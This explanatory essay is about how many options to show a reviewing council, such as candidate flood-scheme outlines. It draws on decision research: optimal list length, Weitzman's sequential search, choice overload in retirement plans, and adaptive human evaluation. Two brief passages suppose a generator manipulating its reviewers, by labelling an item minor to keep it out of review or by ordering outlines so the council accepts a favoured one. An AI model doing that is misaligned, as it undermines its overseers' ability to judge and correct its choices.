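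Higher stakes call for more outlines and closer study of each. When the value of a standard deviation rises from 240 to 960 minutes, the best list grows from about 7 to 17 outlines, and the study time per outline rises from about 9 to 16 minutes. Total review time stays between 35% and 41% of the value of one standard deviation in every row. Under these assumptions about setup and error, a council can set aside a little over a third of that value for review, then divide the time among the outlines.

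A list somewhat shorter than the best one loses little of the net gain if the council spends part of the time it saves studying each outline more closely. At 960 minutes, ten outlines give 96% of the best net gain and take about an hour and a half less time than 17 outlines, and eight still give 92%. Showing too many outlines for a small decision is a worse mistake, because ten outlines at 120 minutes lose almost three quarters of the gain.

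From a baseline of 240 minutes and seven outlines, doubling the stakes lengthens the best list to 10 or 11 outlines, with 12 minutes of study each. Doubling the spread lengthens it to 17 outlines, with 6 minutes each, because larger differences are easier to see. Total review time is about three hours either way.

### When some candidates look better from the start

The table treats all outlines as equally promising before anyone reads them. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, study a chooser who has first impressions and who pays for further information in proportion to the uncertainty it removes. In their simplest case, one option is good and the others are bad. The chooser ranks the options by their initial chance of being the good one, and considers option number K only if

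(chance of option K) ÷ (total chance of the first K options) > 1 ÷ (K + δ)

Here δ is e^(stakes ÷ cost of information) − 1, and the stakes are the difference in value between the good option and a bad one. Suppose the council gives five contractors initial chances of 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%. If the stakes are low enough that δ is 1, it considers only two of them. The number then changes with the stakes as follows:

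| Stakes, compared with that case | δ | Contractors considered |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.4 | 1 |
| The same | 1 | 2 |
| Twice | 3 | 3 |
| Three times | 7 | 4 |
| Four times | 15 | 5 |

A contractor outside the considered set could still be the best, but the council would never choose it, so the engineers can leave it off the list without changing the decision. Each equal increase in the stakes requires only one more place on the list.

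Raising the stakes of a decision can remove options from the list as well as add them. Caplin and colleagues give an example with one safe option of known value and several risky ones. When information is very expensive, the chooser takes the safe option because it needs no study. When information is somewhat cheaper, only the risky options are worth considering. When it is very cheap, the safe option is worth considering again, because the chooser will study the risky ones closely enough to learn when all of them are bad. Only the ratio of stakes to information cost matters in this model, so raising the stakes has the same effect as making information cheaper. A modest repair to the existing flood wall might therefore belong on the list for a minor scheme and for a very large one, but not for one in between.

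### A queue of decisions

So far each minute of the council's time has counted as one minute. When the agenda is long, it should count for more, because a minute spent on one item is lost to the others. Suppose the council has 260 minutes for seven decisions. A standard deviation of quality is worth 960 minutes for a flood scheme, 240 for each of two other decisions, and 60 for each of four small purchases. If the council chose the best list length for each decision separately, it would need 635 minutes in total.

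To make the best use of 260 minutes, the council should account for what each minute could produce elsewhere on the agenda. If that is two minutes' worth of value, the council should halve the value of every standard deviation and look up the result in the first table. The review time then adds up to 260 minutes.

| Decision | Best list if considered alone | Best list in the queue |
|---|---|---|
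| Flood scheme (960 minutes) | 17 outlines, 348 minutes | 10 outlines, 173 minutes |
| Two medium decisions (240 each) | 7 outlines, 94 minutes each | 4 outlines, 44 minutes each |
| Four small purchases (60 each) | 3 outlines, 24 minutes each | 1 outline, unread |

The council uses 41% of the time that seven full reviews would take and gets 74% of their value. If it split its 260 minutes equally, giving each decision 37 minutes, it would get only about two thirds as much value as it does now. If it gave all the time to the flood scheme, it would get about 11% less than it does now.

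Reviewing the small purchases would take the council 98 minutes and add 99 minutes' worth of value, which would be worthwhile if the council had nothing else to do. But spending those 98 minutes on the larger decisions would add at least 195 minutes' worth. If the council is going to accept a single option unread, it might as well take the item off the agenda and let the engineers decide, which means showing the council no options.

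That conclusion depends on the small items really having low stakes. A cheap pump that might fail and flood a street has a wide spread of outcomes, so its price is a poor guide to the stakes. Someone has to sort the agenda before the meeting, and a generator trying to keep an item out of review has a reason to call it minor. If the engineers can already rank the options well, the stakes also have to be higher before any review is worth the effort.

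Reviewers may already ration their attention this way without a rule. The code reviewers He and colleagues studied seem to have given most of the extra changes only a light look. That would be sensible if they saved their comments for the changes that mattered most, but we can't tell from the company's records alone whether they did.

### Do people think better when more is at stake?

The calculations assume that a council with more at stake will spend longer and that the extra time will make it more accurate. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested both assumptions in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students answered questions that have known right answers but often lead people to make systematic mistakes. For each question, they randomly offered one group of students a bonus of about $1.30 and another group about $130, which was more than the median student's monthly income.

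With the larger bonus, students took 39% longer on average, but their accuracy clearly improved on only one of the six kinds of task, a test in which an obvious but wrong answer comes to mind first. The share of correct answers on that test rose from 38% to about 48%. On the other tasks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers could rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the two most abstract tasks, but gains of up to 14 or 18 points remained possible on the more intuitive ones. An extra minute on a problem was associated with an increase of only about one percentage point in the chance of solving it.

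The result for anchoring matters most for a reviewer who sees a ranked list. The researchers gave each student a number of about 20 or about 80, derived from their phone number and birth year, and then asked for estimates such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each extra point in the irrelevant number raised the estimates by about half a point, and the large bonus did not weaken this effect. Unlike the students' number, a generator's ranking is relevant, so a council has some reason to follow it, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that high stakes alone would make the council more independent.

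Enke and colleagues asked 68 economics researchers and students to predict the results. On average, they expected a larger improvement than the study found, forecasting that performance would be about 25% better with the large bonus than with the small one.

These were short puzzles with one answer, whereas reading a contractor's outline for longer does reveal facts that a quick reading misses. Still, more time may not fix some of a council's errors, such as a wrong idea about how floods happen. Suppose its judgement of each outline contains a second error, as large as the spread, that study can't remove. At 960 minutes per standard deviation, the best list still has about 17 outlines, but the best study time for each falls from 16 minutes to 10, and the net gain falls from 994 to 739. The council should then spend less time rereading and more getting advice from someone who doesn't share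 its mistake.

### Retirement plans with too many funds

Saving for retirement is a high-stakes choice. Many US employers offer a 401(k) plan, an account into which workers pay part of their salary before tax and to which the employer often adds money. Workers decide whether to join and which funds to invest in. In *How Much Choice is Too Much?*, Sethi-Iyengar, Huberman and Jiang (2003) examined the 2001 records of 793,794 employees in 647 such plans run by the investment company Vanguard.

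Plans that offered more funds had lower employee participation. After adjustment for pay, age, sex, length of service, neighbourhood wealth, employer contributions and other plan features, every ten additional funds were associated with a drop in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points. The fitted curve falls from 75% participation for plans with two funds to about 60% for plans with 59. Most plans offered between 10 and 30 funds, so the estimates for plans with the most funds are based on few cases. In one regression, ten additional funds were associated with about the same drop as an employer matching rate 11 percentage points lower.

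Higher stakes justify a longer list when the stakes are how much better the best fund is than a typical one. But a worker who gives up on choosing loses the whole benefit of the plan, including the employer's money. Suppose joining is worth $1,000 a year to a worker, and ten extra funds reduce participation from 70% to 68%. The lost participation costs an average of $20 a year per employee, so the extra funds would have to make those who still join about $29 a year better off to break even. When people can easily give up and would lose a lot by doing so, high stakes are a reason to keep the list short.

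Extra funds may do little for people who join a plan. In *Offering versus Choice in 401(k) Plans*, Huberman and Jiang (2006) examined the records of more than half a million participants and found that they typically used three or four funds, whether their plan offered 4 or 59, and tended to split their contributions evenly across them. A longer menu can still help a few people find a fund that suits them much better, but others may choose worse. According to TIAA's *The Effects of Choice Proliferation on Retirement Savings Behavior* (2008), participants with more funds to choose from were more likely to avoid stocks in favour of money market and bond funds, which are safer but usually grow more slowly over a working life.

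The link between menus and participation may not be causal. Employers choose their own menus, and a company whose workers are reluctant to save might differ from others in ways that the researchers could not measure. PLANSPONSOR's *Too Many Fund Choices Can Drive Away Participants* (2003) reports that Vanguard's own researchers also found a 2% fall for every ten investment choices, but this is Vanguard's data again, so it isn't independent confirmation. Another weakness of the data would hide the effect. The researchers didn't know how many funds each plan offered, so they counted those that at least one participant used, which would make a plan with few participants seem to have a shorter menu than it did.

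In Dean and colleagues' overload experiment, people gave up when only cents were at stake. The retirement records suggest that some people also give up when much more money is at stake, though less often than shoppers faced with 24 jams did. Sethi-Iyengar and colleagues propose that employers limit the menu and automatically enrol workers in a standard plan, with the right to opt out. A worker who never looks at the menu effectively accepts a list of one option without reading it. Automatic enrolment protects the employer's contribution, which is most of what is at stake for someone who would not otherwise have joined.

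### How many alternatives managers consider

Managers often make decisions worth far more than an hour of their time after looking at a single option. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, interviewed the participants in 356 decisions at medium to large organisations in the United States and Canada and followed each decision for two years. By his measure, about half of them failed. He sorted them by how the managers had set the direction:

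| How the managers began | Share of decisions | Fully in use after two years |
|---|---|---|
| With a ready-made idea | 37% | 42% |
| By analysing a problem | 26% | 44% |
| By setting an objective | 30% | 58% |
| By showing others why a change was needed | 7% | 92% |

One of the ready-made ideas came from a company that offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence to sell a solar heat pump in exchange for developing one of the pump's key parts. The manufacturer spent eight years looking for a material for that part. Its chief executive never considered a pump without the part or a different way of saving energy, and he dropped the project only when energy became cheaper. By the reasoning of the first table, a project of that size would have justified searching among many designs.

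Managers who set an objective, such as a cost-cutting target, left room for several solutions. Their decisions lasted more often, which is consistent with the benefit of a longer list. But the largest difference in the table is for managers who spent their time persuading colleagues that something had to change, which has little to do with the number of options. Nutt also counts a decision as successful if the organisation kept using it, even if a better option existed. A plan that several people helped to choose may last because they support it.

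*Investigating the success of decision making processes* (2008) found that searching for a solution worked better than imposing a ready-made idea, regardless of how important or urgent the decision was. For a minor decision, though, the improvement from a search may not justify the managers' time. *The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making*, an analysis of 168 decisions, found that managers succeeded most when they combined useful practices from several sources into one solution, although they seldom did this. A generator can sometimes combine its candidates in the same way, so that the reviewer reads one better option instead of several.

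Memex's *How to make better decisions* describes a technology firm whose leaders reviewed decisions they had made ten years earlier. The share that had turned out really well was six times as high when they had considered two alternatives as when they had considered one. The original study is probably Gemünden and Hauschildt's *Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (1985). The sixfold difference comes from one firm and may rest on a small number of successes, and the leaders were judging their own decisions. Memex's account also reports that 70% of important strategic decisions had only one alternative, and attributes the figure to Nutt's research. In Nutt's 1999 article, 37% of decisions began with a ready-made idea, or 63% including those in which managers went straight from a problem to a quick remedy.

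Records of this kind can't show how a second option would have affected the decisions that lacked one. Suppose half of a firm's decisions have enough time and money and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are rushed and succeed 30% of the time. Managers consider several options in 80% of the well-resourced decisions and in 20% of the rushed ones. Decisions with several options will then succeed 70% of the time and those with one option 40% of the time, even if the number of options makes no difference.

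The bias can also run the other way. *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity* (Nutt, 1998) measured a decision's complexity by the number of alternatives, the number of criteria and how difficult the managers found it. If managers look at more options when the problem is harder, decisions with longer lists will fail more often, and a search that helped may seem to have done harm. Managers also stop looking when the first idea is obviously good, which makes considering only one option look better than it is. A firm could measure the effect more reliably by randomly varying the number of options in a run of similar purchases and recording both the results and the time spent. That would work for routine decisions, which are frequent enough to compare, but hardly for a flood defence that a town builds once in a generation.

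## Showing options in stages instead of fixing the number

In the lists so far, the generator fixes k before anyone reads anything, so a council that receives seven outlines reads all seven even if the first is excellent. If the engineers hand over one outline at a time, the council can read until it finds a good one and save the time of reviewing the rest.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, worked out the best way to do this. In his problem, Pandora faces a row of closed boxes. She knows the probability distribution of the reward in each, pays to open a box, and finally keeps the best reward she has found. He gives every box a reservation price, or reservation value. This is the size of a sure reward, z, that would make her indifferent between keeping it and paying c to open the box. If she learns the contents at once,

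c = the average amount by which the box's reward exceeds z, counting rewards below z as an excess of zero.

Pandora then only needs to open the closed box with the highest reservation value at each step, and stop as soon as her best reward so far exceeds the reservation value of every box still closed. Each reservation value depends only on its own option, so the generator can work it out separately.

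### One outline at a time

Suppose the council judges outlines without error, their quality is normally distributed, each takes 10 minutes to read, and one standard deviation of quality is worth 120 minutes. Reading an outline then takes time worth 0.083 standard deviations. For a normal distribution, the average excess over z is φ(z) − z × Φ(−z). At z = 1 this is 0.242 − 0.159 = 0.083, which matches the reading time, so the reservation value is one standard deviation above the mean.

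About 16% of outlines are that good, so the council reads 6.3 on average before it finds one. The outline it accepts averages 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, and subtracting 0.53 for reading leaves a net value of 1.00. The best fixed list has seven outlines, with an expected best of 1.35 and a net value of 0.77 after subtracting 0.58 for reading. The difference is worth about 28 minutes.

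| Design | Outlines read, on average | Quality of the pick | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at once | 7 | 1.35 | 0.77 |
| The same seven, one at a time | 4.4 | 1.26 | 0.90 |
| A pool of ten, one at a time | 5.2 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| An unlimited pool, one at a time | 6.3 | 1.53 | 1.00 |

A little over half of the gain comes from stopping early. Given the same seven outlines, the council on average accepts a slightly worse one but reads 2.6 fewer. The rest of the gain comes from being able to continue past seven, because 30% of lists of seven contain no outline that is at least one standard deviation above the mean.

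Reading in stages beats the best fixed list by about 0.2 standard deviations over a wide range of stakes. If a standard deviation is worth 51 minutes, staging nets 0.50 standard deviations and the best fixed list nets 0.25. If it is worth 1,178 minutes, staging nets 2.00 and the fixed list 1.83. Staging doubles the net value of a small review and adds about a tenth to that of a large one.

### Which outline to read first

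Weitzman's rule can put an unpromising option first. In his own example, a firm can research two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes twice as long, and saves 240 with a probability of 20% and nothing otherwise. With interest at 10% per period, researching alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the firm can stop if omega succeeds and can still research alpha if it fails.

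The same applies to outlines that look different beforehand. Suppose the engineers estimate that one outline is average, with the usual uncertainty, and that another is half a standard deviation better and half as uncertain. The first has a reservation value of 1.00 and the second 0.80, so the council should read the first one first. Ordering the list by estimated quality would reverse this. If the council could read only one outline, however, it should read the second.

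The rule ignores how bad an option might be, since the council can always reject it after reading. It also assumes that the council cannot choose an option without reading it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, drops that assumption and finds that both the reading order and the stopping rule may change. Reading a safe outline wastes effort if the council would accept it anyway.

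### When staging gains less

A council may need to see several outlines before it can judge any of them. Showing them three at a time lowers its net benefit only slightly, from 1.00 to 0.95. If it has to compare all the options, showing them in stages has no advantage. Stages can still work when seeing one option teaches the council about the others. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values still work for many kinds of learning, although Weitzman had expected the best strategy to become very complicated in that case.

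**Options that can be withdrawn.** If contractors withdraw outlines that the council passes over, the council has to lower its standard as the pool runs out. If it can accept the last of ten outlines unread, it nets 0.89, compared with 0.95 when it can return to earlier outlines. Plans don't expire, so the generator can avoid this loss for them. When offers do expire, the council might pay to keep one open. Marcu and Noussair (2022), in *Sequential Search with a Price Freeze Option*, tested such a payment in the laboratory and found that behaviour broadly matched the optimal model.

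If the council has time for at most four outlines, reading them one at a time gives a net value of 0.74, compared with 0.70 for reading all four. Being able to continue adds little when the meeting is about to end.

If the council's errors in judging options after reading them are as large as the spread among the options, the gain from showing options in stages rather than using the best fixed list falls from 0.23 to 0.17 standard deviations. This assumes that the council compares corrected estimates with the reservation value.

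The council can anchor on the first outline and judge the rest against it, and the generator decides which outline comes first. In a pool of ten, an average of 1.6 outlines are more than one standard deviation above the mean. A generator that can identify these outlines and favours one of them can put it first, and the council will accept it. Random order, the earlier remedy for anchoring, prevents this but loses the order set by the reservation values.

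### How people stop

A reviewer who sets the wrong standard can lose the whole gain:

| The council accepts the first outline above | Outlines read, on average | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.87 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 15.0 | 0.69 |

Any standard between about 0.3 and 1.4 beats the best fixed list. Setting the standard too high does more harm than setting it too low by the same amount, so a cap on the number of outlines is useful. A council that read all ten outlines would still net 0.71.

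Experiments find that people search too much in some conditions and too little in others. Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people gather information about uncertain options before choosing. They gathered too much when information was costly and too little when it was cheap, and lost between 10% and 25% of their potential payoffs. In the *Consumer Sequential Search* experiment, where earlier options could become unavailable, people also searched too little when searching was free.

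For comparison, the best fixed list in the example earns 23% less than perfect stopping would. If councils made errors as large as these participants did, the worst councils would do about as well with seven outlines at once as with staging, and the best would keep more than half of the gain from staging. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough guide.

*Pandora's Rules in the Laboratory*, by Lykopoulos, Voucharas and Xefteris, also tested the order of opening. Sixty people played 100 rounds with two boxes, half of them under Weitzman's conditions. One box had a 25% chance of containing 100 coins, and the other had a 50% chance of containing a prize that varied from 41 to 99 coins. Opening a box cost 20 coins. The reservation value of a box like these is prize − (cost ÷ chance of success), which is 20 for the risky box and the prize minus 40 for the safe one. Players should therefore open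 the safe box first when its prize is above 60.

Under Weitzman's conditions, half of the participants opened the right box first in 74% of rounds and made every move correctly in 58%. They did not improve over the 100 rounds. The other half could also take the second box unopened, which made it best to start with the risky box every time. They made every move correctly in 75% of rounds and improved with practice. The difference in learning disappeared when the researchers kept the safe prize constant, which suggests that a rule is harder to learn when it changes from case to case.

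People can learn when to stop with enough practice. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019) found that people who searched repeatedly from the same distributions came close to the best stopping rule. An official who approves purchases every week might learn this way, but a council that commissions one flood scheme won't. The engineers can help by calculating the reservation value and describing an outline that would just reach it.

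Reviewers can also spend too long on one option. Sanjurjo (2017), in *Search with Multiple Attributes*, found that people who had to uncover several features of each option searched too deeply within one before moving on. A council might read a whole outline even though the first page shows that the option costs too much. Putting the decisive facts on the first page would let the council stop sooner.

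### A short list first, and more on request

Few councils will want to decide after every outline whether to go on. A simpler design shows a short list and offers one more batch. In the example, a good version shows four outlines, then six more if the council asks. The council should ask when the best of the four is less than 0.86 standard deviations above the mean, which happens 42% of the time. It reads 6.5 outlines on average and nets 0.87, a little under half of the possible gain. If it could instead ask for three more outlines as often as it liked, it would net 0.95.

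Asking for a second batch must take little time. If it requires an extra 30-minute meeting on top of the reading, even a good two-step design (six outlines and then six more) nets only 0.80, and a single list of seven is nearly as good and easier to organise. A second batch also has the advantage that the council doesn't have to decide in advance how many outlines to read. Deciding this in advance is one of the habits that can produce choice overload in de Lara and Dean's model.

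The council needs to know how many candidates there were and how the engineers chose among them to decide whether to ask for more outlines, so the earlier advice to report both matters even more here. If the engineers drew the list at random, the remaining outlines are as good on average as those on it. If they put the most promising first, the rest are probably weaker, and a council that doesn't know this will ask for more too often.

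The chance of finding something better is a poor guide on its own to whether the council should ask for more outlines. If the best of the four is one standard deviation above the mean, at least one of six unseen random outlines will beat it 65% of the time. But the average improvement is worth only 49 minutes and reading six outlines takes 60, so the council should not ask. If the best is only half a standard deviation above the mean, the average improvement is worth about 95 minutes and the council should ask. The engineers should therefore give the expected gain in the same units as the reading time.

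When the engineers know the scores but not the priorities, they can be more definite about what they left out. They can tell a town council that sees only plans A and C that a third plan scores 7 on both criteria, and that leaving it out loses at most 14% of the best plan's value. This takes one sentence, and a council that cares equally about both criteria will know to ask for the third plan.

### Spending quick judgements where they count

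The engineers may also need people's help to draw up the short list. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, study how to find the best k of many candidates with a limited budget of human judgements. An evaluator can either rate one candidate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or say which of two is better. A rating is quick and gives a rough idea of quality, but rarely separates two good candidates. A comparison separates them better, but most early comparisons are wasted. With 80 candidates and eight places, for example, a random pair has less than a 1% chance of containing two that belong on the list.

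Their method chooses one judgement at a time:

1. It starts with the same bell-curve estimate of quality for every candidate and updates the estimates after each judgement.
2. It finds a cut-off that k candidates would exceed on average.
3. For each candidate, it estimates the expected loss from having it on the wrong side of the cut-off. A candidate on the list causes a loss if it is really below the cut-off, and one off the list causes a loss if it is really above.
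4. It picks the rating or comparison that should reduce the total loss most for its cost.

Near the end of the budget, the method switches to a short-sighted rule under which a judgement counts as useful only if it could change the list immediately. If this rule is used from the start, it often gets stuck, because a single answer, whether yes or no, may be too weak to change the list.

Goldberger and Rudi tested the method on simulated evaluators, with 10 to 160 candidates and a budget equal to four ratings per candidate. Ratings were right 75% of the time and comparisons 85%, but each comparison used as much of the budget as two or three ratings. In a typical case, the method used the first half of the budget mostly for ratings, spread almost evenly across candidates at first, and then moved to comparisons between candidates near the cut-off.

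The nearest thing to a fixed design in their tests spends half of the budget on ratings, then half on comparisons. Its lists fell further short of the true best k than the method's did in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29%. It did slightly better in the other two, but chance could explain the difference. Using ratings alone was much worse, with a shortfall 1.3 to 16 times as large. These figures compare the quality of lists for the same budget, so they don't show how much evaluator time the method would save for a given quality. The half-and-half design still chose adaptively which candidates to judge, and a schedule that fixed those choices too would probably do worse.

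The method can work in batches, which makes it easier to organise. Splitting the budget into 32 rounds increased the shortfall by 5% to 8%, but splitting it into only four increased it by 31% to 145%. Wrong assumptions about the evaluators usually increased the shortfall less. The worst cases came when evaluators were much more accurate than assumed, which made the shortfall 41% higher with 80 candidates and 74% higher with 160 than it was for a method given their true accuracy.

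All of this assumes that every candidate has one true quality, but the flood plans don't have one when residents' priorities differ. The residents' votes would favour a plan like B, which most people find acceptable, and the method could drop A and C.
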